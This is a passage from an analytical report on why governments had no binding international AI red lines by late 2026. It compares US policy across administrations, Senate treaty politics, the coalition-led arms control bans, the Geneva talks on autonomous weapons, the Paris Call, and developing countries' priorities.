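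Refusing to take part can also produce the result officials fear. China founded the new organisation in Shanghai without American involvement, and the United States will have no vote there unless it joins. Nawar warns that countries that do not help draft standards may later have to adopt standards written by others. This risk is smaller for the United States than for most countries, because foreign companies will probably still want access to its market and models.

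It is unclear whether Kratsios and Trump meant to rule out narrow prohibitions. Both rejected "governance" and "control", but neither said whether he would accept a ban that created no new institution. The vote on autonomous weapons suggests that they would have refused at least a ban on those weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a shared principle with China on military AI, which suggests more flexibility over human control.

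### How the previous administration differed

President Joe Biden's government took part in most of the international work on AI and led some of it. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 and the Council of Europe convention on the day it opened for signature. It also drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024, and gathered more than 120 co-sponsors. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the United States convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024. In a statement at that meeting, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked Secretary of State Antony Blinken for American leadership in AI governance.

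| Subject | Biden administration | Trump administration since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Refused the Paris statement, endorsed the New Delhi declaration |
| General Assembly | Drafted the first resolution on AI | Voted against appointing the scientific panel |
| Resolutions on autonomous weapons | Voted for them in 2023 and 2024 | Voted against in 2025 |
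| Security Council | Convened a meeting on AI | Rejected global governance of AI twice |
| Human control of weapons | Affirmed it with China for nuclear weapons | Claimed an understanding with China on military operations |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed | Not ratified |
| New binding prohibitions on AI | None proposed | None proposed |

The large differences in the first four rows followed directly from the 2024 election, but the last row did not change. Biden's diplomats preferred non-binding rules on autonomous weapons to a treaty. When the Council of Europe drafted its convention, they pressed for each state to decide how far the convention would apply to private companies.

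The Biden administration was cautious even about a promise that would have constrained it little. In February 2023 the United States published a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI and invited other states to endorse it. The first version said states should keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that sentence was gone by November, when the United States announced the first group of endorsing states. Biden affirmed the same principle with Xi Jinping a year later, so his government still held it but had been willing to leave it out of a text meant for many countries.

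### The Senate and the treaties the United States has not joined

Because ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since 1967, so a treaty needs support from both.

The three best-known refusals happened in different ways. In 1996, President Bill Clinton signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. Presidents of both parties have supported the Law of the Sea Convention since it was changed in 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators said they would oppose it, exactly enough to defeat it. Clinton declined to sign the landmine treaty because the armed forces wanted to keep their mines in Korea.

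In all three cases the United States followed at least part of the treaty anyway. It has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, and it accepts most of the law of the sea as customary law. American governments are often more willing to follow a rule than to promise to follow it, which would be a problem for any binding red line on AI.

The Senate does approve some treaties. It consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, to the New START treaty on nuclear arms by 71 to 26 in 2010, and to the Kigali Amendment on greenhouse gases by 69 to 27 in 2022. Each had support from the armed forces or American industry. But the chemical weapons vote came more than four years after the United States signed, and the Kigali vote came almost six years after states adopted the text. Only the vote on New START, a two-country treaty, came within a year of signing.

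A president can also make some binding agreements without the Senate. Barack Obama's government accepted the Minamata Convention on mercury this way in 2013, on the grounds that existing American law already allowed it to meet the obligations. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons might qualify, since human control is already American policy. But the next president can leave such an agreement just as easily. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and Trump has withdrawn from it twice.

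The Senate's power over treaties matters mainly after negotiations end, and governments never began negotiating a treaty on AI red lines. That power could still have discouraged a president who expected to lose the vote from seeking one. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it. Senators would probably be at least as hostile to a cap on AI training that did not bind China.

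### If the 2024 election had gone the other way

How far would governments have got toward a binding agreement by December 2026 if Vice President Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election? Harris had represented the United States at Bletchley Park and would probably have kept many of Biden's officials.

The strongest argument that a Harris administration would have made a real difference starts with the statement on AI and nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Her administration could have spent 2025 trying to bring in Britain, France and Russia, and then proposed making the statement binding. It would not have voted against the scientific panel, and might well have joined the countries that asked for binding safety measures in September 2026. After the summer's AI incidents, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asking for international rules, it could have supported a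 General Assembly resolution to open negotiations on one or two narrow red lines.

A Harris administration may not have secured a binding agreement either. Biden's government had almost four years and proposed no binding prohibition on AI. It also began the chip controls that China resents, and Harris would have faced the same rivalry. Russia would still have opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. The incidents that alarmed other governments became public only between July and September 2026, which left little time to negotiate. Republicans won 53 Senate seats in 2024, and with the same Senate results, Harris would have needed at least 20 Republican votes to ratify a treaty.

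A rough calculation can help weigh these arguments. Take a negotiating mandate for a binding ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and suppose that:

- the chance that Harris would have proposed it was one in three
- the chance that China and enough other nuclear-armed states would then have agreed to negotiate was one in two
- the chance that they would have settled the forum and wording before the end of 2026 was two in three

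Multiplying these probabilities gives one chance in nine. If the earlier statement made the other states' consent almost certain, the chance would double to two in nine. These figures are guesses, but it is hard to get the chance above one half without assuming that Harris would have been far bolder than Biden.

A finished text would have been even less likely, and ratification by the deadline almost impossible. Even a mandate for a cap on training was unlikely whoever won the election, because China's position and the difficulty of verification would have been the same. The election therefore probably decided whether the United States would help or obstruct early diplomacy on narrow red lines, but probably not whether states would have a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

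American opposition to global rules depends partly on particular leaders, elections or events. The rejection of UN bodies and the changed votes are specific to the Trump administration. They were part of a wider policy that went beyond AI, and in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. The reluctance to accept new binding prohibitions is older and would persist under different leaders.

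### What changed in the autumn of 2026

Trump's tone on AI risk softened between September and November. On 14 September he called the existential threat a "hoax", and Roytburg reports that Trump thought the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a "high IQ". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it (Washington Examiner). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters).

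On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" which needed careful management. Bloomberg reported that he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation". By then he had accepted that AI carries risks and that some American safeguards might be useful, but he had not changed his position on international rules since September.

The task force is ambiguous evidence. A president who thought AI risk was entirely a hoax would have little need for one, and putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests concern about security. But the task force could just as easily be a way to keep decisions under US control. The agreements with China to hold a regular dialogue and report incidents fit the same policy, because they don't require either country to accept a limit.

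An American vote for a resolution that opens negotiations on a prohibition, even a very narrow one, would be a clear change of policy on red lines. Abstaining where the United States previously voted no would be a smaller sign. Trump could also publish a joint statement with Xi, with matching English and Chinese wording, that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons, and then offer to make it binding. More remarks in favour of guardrails, or an American law on testing, would not amount to a change of policy on red lines.

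The G20, a group of large economies, will provide an early test of American opposition to global rules. Britain takes over its presidency from the United States in 2027, and Hendrix reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, promised to make AI central to it. Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, so he has better access to Washington than most leaders who want international rules. If American officials agree to discuss specific prohibitions at the G20, they will have moved further towards such rules than they did at any point in 2026.

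## The lack of a coalition of states to lead

States that want a ban can write one without the countries that oppose it. Coalitions of states started and led negotiations for treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons without the great powers. According to this explanation, states had no binding red lines on AI by the end of 2026 because no group of governments was ready to do the same.

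### Landmines and the Ottawa process

Governments first discussed landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In May 1996 they tightened the existing limits on landmines but did not ban them.

Canada then invited governments that wanted a full ban to a conference in Ottawa in October. Fifty took part, and Lloyd Axworthy used the conference to call for a treaty by the end of 1997. He had told the Red Cross and the main campaigners in advance, but hardly any of the governments. Austria, Belgium, Norway and South Africa were among the states that then ran the process with Canada.

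Three meetings in 1997 were decisive for the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In Vienna in February, governments discussed Austria's draft. In Brussels in June, 97 governments signed a declaration in favour of a total ban. The final negotiation opened in Oslo in September under rules that let two thirds of the participants adopt a text. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, but the other participants refused, and the United States never joined the treaty.

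Campaigners lobbied ministers at home and attended the talks in Oslo. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had also published a study in 1996, endorsed by officers from several countries, that found landmines had rarely decided a battle. Defence ministers could cite it in reply to their own generals.

The treaty changed what many non-members did. About 50 countries had once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did, and legal trade had almost stopped. In 2014 the United States limited its use of them to Korea, but it dropped that limit in 2020, restored it in 2022 and sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

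### Cluster munitions and the Oslo process

Cluster munitions scatter small explosives, many of which fail to go off and later kill civilians. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on them. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, immediately announced that Norway would start talks outside the CCW.

In February 2007, 46 of the 49 states that came to Oslo agreed to finish a treaty on cluster munitions by the end of 2008. Norway led the process with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. After meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008.

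Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave them up two days before the negotiations ended. The negotiators had made this easier by letting treaty members keep fighting alongside allies that use the weapons, which mattered to NATO countries.

The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, but the United States still had old stocks and sent some to Ukraine in 2023. It had earlier tried to negotiate a weaker protocol on them in the CCW. About 50 states rejected that text in 2011 because they thought it would make the weapons respectable again. States can therefore use the consensus rule to protect a strong treaty, as well as to block one.

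### The nuclear weapons ban

Supporters of a nuclear ban used the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote. Norway, Mexico and Austria first hosted conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to open negotiations, and the following July 122 states voted for the finished treaty. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

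The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which is a nuclear-armed state or a NATO member. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but no state has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

Landmines and cluster munitions were useful to the great powers, but their armies could do without them. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are central to the defence of the states that have them. The three cases suggest that a treaty written by other states has the most influence on non-members when they would lose little by complying.

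### Autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are the closest test of this explanation. The proposed red line is narrow, most states want a treaty, and they have been discussing one in the same forum where states failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions.

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts followed, and in 2019 states accepted its 11 nonbinding guiding principles.

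The Japan Times (2021) reported that a review conference in December 2021 ended without progress because Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any step towards binding measures. Seven months later the expert group adopted a report that Acheson (2022) called "hollowed out" in *Road to nowhere*. Most delegations had supported the stronger original draft.

In 2023 the parties asked the group to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme. This wording let opponents of a treaty take part without agreeing to produce one.

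Supporters also worked outside Geneva. Austria led the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and hosted a conference of more than 140 states in Vienna in April 2024. More than 150 states have voted for each year's resolution since 2023. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, 5 voted against and 9 abstained, according to Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules*, a comparison of press reports.

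Support for starting negotiations grew quickly in the last year. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025). The women's peace organisation WILPF reported that the number passed 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, when a group of African states joined. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument*). The counts are not strictly comparable, because a state can favour a binding treaty without accepting a particular draft as the starting point.

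The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a forum in New York, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the report a floor to build on, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria's foreign minister offered at the forum to work with any state willing to negotiate, but she still asked the CCW to open the negotiations.

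### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what should follow the expert group. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaigners speak. Semblen and the Associated Press describe the main positions.

| States | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control |
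| Switzerland, as chair | A binding protocol within two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiations, with the legal status left open |
| United States | A non-binding agreement within five years |
| Russia and Israel | No negotiations |

The United States, Russia and Israel all argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed decision weakened as the conference ran into the night:

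1. By Thursday evening, delegations had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
3. Overnight, supporters accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. the text proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
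5. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

On Saturday 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies' accounts agree with Løvold's main points. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

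The evidence about the final night points mainly to Russia, whose delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Even if Russia had given way, the United States might still have refused a binding result. According to Semblen, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel were also resisting binding rules.

The verb "elaborate" may matter less than the campaigners suggest. A committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime did produce a binding treaty, but its mandate specified a convention. The Geneva decision specified only "an instrument" and required consensus on it, so Russia or the United States can still keep the instrument from becoming binding. The decision is therefore not a mandate for the treaty negotiations that António Guterres had wanted states to open by the end of 2026.

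### Why the majority did not leave

Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven states that proposed negotiations in Geneva, had also led the cluster munitions process, so they knew how to take a negotiation out of the CCW. By early December 2026 none had announced that it would do so, although only two weeks had passed since the conference.

They had some reason to stay in the expert group. A ban that the main producers ignored would do little to protect civilians in the wars where armies are most likely to use autonomous weapons. The group's draft also improved enough each year to make another year of talks seem worthwhile. European governments were also less willing to give up a weapon than they had been in 1997, because both sides in the war in Ukraine were fighting largely with drones.

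However, waiting lost a lot of time. Norway took negotiations on cluster munitions outside the CCW as soon as the 2006 conference failed, and had a treaty 18 months later. If a government had done the same for autonomous weapons after the CCW talks failed in December 2021, it would have had five years before the deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Willing states could probably have agreed a binding treaty in that time. The lack of a coalition ready to leave the CCW explains the absence of such a treaty better than a lack of support does.

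### Who might have led on AI in general

Norway and Finland came closest to leading a coalition for red lines. Their call of September 2026 attracted states from five continents, but it did not name a prohibition or set a date for a treaty. That month, the Center on International Cooperation described coalitions of like-minded states as one of three tracks for governing AI, alongside the UN and the US–China talks. But none of these coalitions had made a specific red line its goal.

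*France* had the most diplomatic weight. It hosted the Paris summit in 2025, brought frontier AI to the Security Council and organised the Paris Call of November 2026. But President Emmanuel Macron used the 2025 summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and France had lobbied to weaken the EU's rules on general-purpose models. In Geneva it would not insist on a binding treaty. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that the groups agreed on 3 December 2026 to work together to "win the AI race". France hoped to catch up with the leading developers, so it had less reason to propose limits on them.

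Canada had led the effort to ban landmines and signed the Paris Call and the call by Norway and Finland. In 1997 it could defy the United States with little risk, because mines hardly mattered to trade between the two countries. It was in a weaker position in 2025. That June it dropped a tax on digital services, which fell mainly on American companies, after President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. The same month its AI minister said the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

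*Brazil* was willing to lead on weapons. It helped start the nuclear weapons ban and was one of the seven states that proposed negotiations in Geneva. On civilian AI it worked mainly through larger groups. In July 2025 it hosted a summit of the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia and India, where leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. BRICS could hardly have started a treaty against the wishes of China or Russia, and many of its members were more interested in access to AI than in limits.

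*Singapore* has good relations with both Washington and Beijing and has brought their scientists together to discuss AI safety. It usually protects those relations by avoiding causes that divide the great powers. It has not joined the bans on landmines or cluster munitions, and it abstained in the vote on the nuclear weapons ban. Singapore could plausibly host negotiations, but it is unlikely to start them against American opposition.

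The *European Union* already had a binding list of prohibited AI uses, which the others lacked, and could have proposed parts of it as a treaty. But its AI Act does not cover military uses, its foreign policy usually needs the agreement of all 27 members, and it was postponing some of its own rules. It was only an observer in Geneva.

These governments had different reasons for holding back, but all of them depended on American or Chinese technology and markets. The Global Call also did not settle on specific red lines, so a minister who wanted to imitate Axworthy in 2025 would first have had to decide what to ban.

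### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies and four non-profit organisations also signed, and others may join later. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

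Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The signatories also supported outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French Center for AI Safety, which helped to organise the Global Call, said the text lacked teeth.

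No government used the Paris Call to start negotiations on a treaty. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), as the published text is titled, describes its aim as laying the foundations for safe adoption of AI. Governments that want companies' signatures also have to settle for wording the companies will accept. By contrast, landmine manufacturers had no say over the treaty text in Oslo in 1997. The companies' support has some value because they would have to build the shutdown mechanisms, but a promise from the governments to make the same commitments law would have been more useful.

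Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). But the G20 decides by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so Britain would face much the same obstacle as treaty supporters in Geneva.

The table compares these initiatives with the earlier coalitions.

| Initiative | Named a prohibition | Set a deadline for a treaty | Could proceed over objections | Result by early December 2026 |
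|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty |
| Cluster munitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Proposed, not agreed | No | More talks until 2028 |
| Norwegian and Finnish call | No | No | Yes | Declaration |
| Paris Call | No | No | Yes | Declaration |

### The case against a treaty without the great powers

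A treaty that left out the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that build frontier AI. Members could regulate Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but neither leads the field. A cap on training would slow these companies but not their larger American and Chinese competitors. The members would then depend more on foreign models and be hardly any safer from a loss of control over AI, which could start in any country.

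The nuclear ban is a discouraging precedent for such a cap, because the great powers see frontier AI as closer in importance to nuclear weapons than to landmines. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty also suggest that members may leave when a hostile neighbour has not joined. If a rival outside the agreement used AI to attack a member's power grid, its government would be under pressure to drop any limit on the member's own defences.

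A small treaty could make a larger one harder to reach. Governments might say they had dealt with the problem, and the great powers might refuse to join a text others had written. This risk is easy to exaggerate, since the United States and China were not negotiating a larger treaty.

### What such a treaty could still do

A coalition can use access to its market to influence countries and companies outside it. In the ozone treaty, parties agreed to ban imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members of an AI treaty could similarly bar companies from selling a model unless its developer had shown that the model met certain rules. The EU alone is a market of about 450 million people, and in 2025 most of the leading American developers, though not Meta, signed its voluntary code for general-purpose models.

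A coalition can use access to its market to enforce a rule only if complying costs a developer less than leaving. If members provide 20% of a developer's profits, it should accept any rule that costs less than that. Refusing to help with biological weapons would cost far less. A cap on training might cost more, because customers outside the coalition could move to a competitor with larger models. A developer could also sell a restricted version to members and carry on as before in other countries, so market access protects members better than the world as a whole.

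The United States could retaliate too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A large coalition could withstand such threats better than Canada could alone, but its members would have to agree in advance to share the losses.

Chip production offers more powerful leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government could in theory demand safety rules in return for exports, but this would be a very risky first step for a new coalition. Some essential parts of the machines come from the United States, which could cut off ASML's supply, and the Netherlands relies on American military protection.

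Narrow red lines are much better suited to a treaty of this kind. Without American or Chinese consent, members could make AI-generated sexual images of children a crime, help each other's police and act against companies that profit from the images. They could also prohibit companies from selling AI that passes itself off as human. Such a treaty might set a norm that spread to other countries, as the landmine ban did, and it would protect the members' own citizens even if the norm did not spread.

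A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would need different leaders, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and a promise by Norway or Brazil would change nothing. France and Britain were better placed, since both had joined the United States in 2022 in saying they would keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could have turned that statement into a two-country treaty and invited the other seven nuclear-armed states to join. Neither government is known to have proposed such a treaty.

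## Development priorities in the Global South

A few governments can start a treaty by themselves, but a global treaty also needs the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. According to this explanation, states had not agreed on binding red lines by the end of 2026 because many of these countries wanted access to AI more than they wanted prohibitions, and distrusted limits designed by the countries already leading in AI.

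### Many votes, few chips

The Group of 77 (G77), the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, has more than 130 members, which is over two thirds of the General Assembly. If they vote together, they can pass or defeat any resolution there, including one to open treaty negotiations.

Countries in the Global South own very little of the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries, including rich ones, share the remaining 10%. A cap on training would set the same limit for every country, but only the leaders would already have reached it. A country short of doctors and teachers might lose help from AI that it badly wants because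 of a danger that foreign companies created. Poorer countries have long objected on similar grounds to paying for climate change.

Recent events gave governments in the Global South reasons for distrust. The export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 cut off every foreign user, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). The following week, the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. Ministers in other countries could reasonably suspect that safety limits would also determine who gets the technology.

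But poorer countries have reasons to want limits too. They have fewer specialists to defend banks and hospitals against AI hackers, and almost no influence over AI developers.

### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park to be held in a developing country. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

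The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, energy and the use of AI in science. Only one concerns security and trust, for which the declaration recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" alongside technical solutions and suitable policies. It neither proposes nor argues against prohibitions.

Within days, 91 countries and organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). They included the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. A text acceptable to all six was unlikely to forbid much, so its lack of prohibitions is poor evidence that developing countries in particular kept them out.

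### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July 2026, António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants at a related meeting in Geneva also wanted agreed red lines, and a safety system that does not concentrate expertise in the West.

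The governments' discussions did not produce any. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, and their summary lists four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- international cooperation

The abstract in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists no prohibitions. The Dialogue had no power to negotiate a treaty. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* explains that military AI was also outside its mandate, so the Dialogue could not cover nuclear launch or autonomous weapons.

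Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building means providing the training, institutions and equipment that a country needs to use and regulate AI. The governments included rich ones, though, and a government that ranks safety lower does not necessarily oppose it.

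Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals. It suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The proposal would not ban anything, but negotiators of a red line would need many of the same terms and categories.

### What the blocs asked for

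In Geneva, Uruguay's delegation read out the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, finance and technology transfer. The statement supported human oversight and safeguards but proposed no prohibitions.

In New York two months earlier, the G77 had gone further, saying that voluntary approaches alone were "insufficient to address systemic risks", which could be an argument for binding rules. But in the same speech, the group warned that restricting the flow of technology might widen the gap between countries, so it would probably object to a treaty that made chips harder to buy. More than 130 governments have to accept these speeches, and China joins in them, so they only roughly indicate what any one member wants.

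The South Centre is a research organisation that developing countries run together. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for one binding rule, which would make technology transfer mandatory. For regulation, it prefers "interoperability, not uniformity", so that each country can adapt the rules to its own conditions. That conflicts with the view of Stuart Russell and colleagues that a good red line applies in the same way everywhere.

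The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. Its five priorities are to gain AI's benefits, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, attract investment, and promote cooperation. An international ban is not among them. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI.

Campaigners used stronger language. In a joint statement published by the African policy group CIPESA (2026) before the Dialogue, they said AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". Lean (2026) reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the same groups wanted "a South-led AI paradigm".

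### Shanghai's offer and Washington's reply

On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, 29 states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 13 African members and five from Latin America and the Caribbean. WAICO will train people, match countries with suppliers and encourage open-source AI. In November China became the first member to ratify the agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

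WAICO's announced priorities do not include prohibitions. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which opened in Shanghai the next day, said AI must always remain under human control and called on leading companies to add guardrails, but did not list anything AI must never do.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes WAICO as a project to build capacity in the Global South, separate from the UN's work. It also reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is about eight per country each year if spread over some 130 countries.

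A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor that China's promises of partnership "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure". *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) found that some officials in developing countries were wary of both the US and China. Nkundwe Mwasaga, who directs Tanzania's technology commission, said "America leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up". Mwasaga is developing a national system that start-ups can build with either country's models.

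The United States made its counter-offer through the G20. On 2 September ministers meeting in North Carolina adopted the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines that favour light regulation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all the G20 nations had endorsed them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the meeting's results as a better offer than WAICO. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists six subjects, including workforce training, intellectual property and supply chains, and none is a fund for poorer countries.

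The offer discouraged heavy regulation of any kind, so it was closer to opposing red lines than anything said in New Delhi or Shanghai. It was also a change from the previous year, when South Africa chaired the G20 and set up a task force that supported equal participation by all nations. South Centre (2025) welcomed that support.

Developing countries did not divide neatly between the two powers. India, Nigeria and Mexico are not on SESEC's list of WAICO members. Chile, Costa Rica and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, and Kazakhstan joined both it and WAICO. Kenya and South Africa helped found WAICO and were among the first to support the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier AI. They evidently saw no conflict between seeking access and asking for safety rules.

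### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, and all other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty feel that its five recognised nuclear-armed states have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and still has around 12,000. The five point to the size of that cut, but all of them are modernising their remaining weapons. After India tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, exporting countries formed a group to restrict nuclear sales. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which gave a country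 that had never joined the treaty access to the same trade as states that had kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons.

India objected to the treaty itself. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

The table shows what a similar bargain over AI might contain.

| Nuclear bargain | What happened | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
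| Most members give up nuclear weapons | Nearly all complied | Members refuse to train or host models above a cap |
| Members share peaceful technology | Exporters restricted sales, and much of the aid depends on voluntary payments | Guaranteed access to chips, models and training |
| Nuclear-armed members work towards disarmament | Large cuts, but no disarmament | The leading countries accept the cap first |
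| Members review the treaty every five years | The 2015 and 2022 reviews ended without an agreed text | Limits lapse if the promised help does not arrive |

The help need not be expensive. Guterres has asked for a $3 billion global fund for AI. That would buy 100,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each, or 1,000 for each of 100 countries. The five American technology companies together expected to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, a rate of about $3 billion every day and a half.

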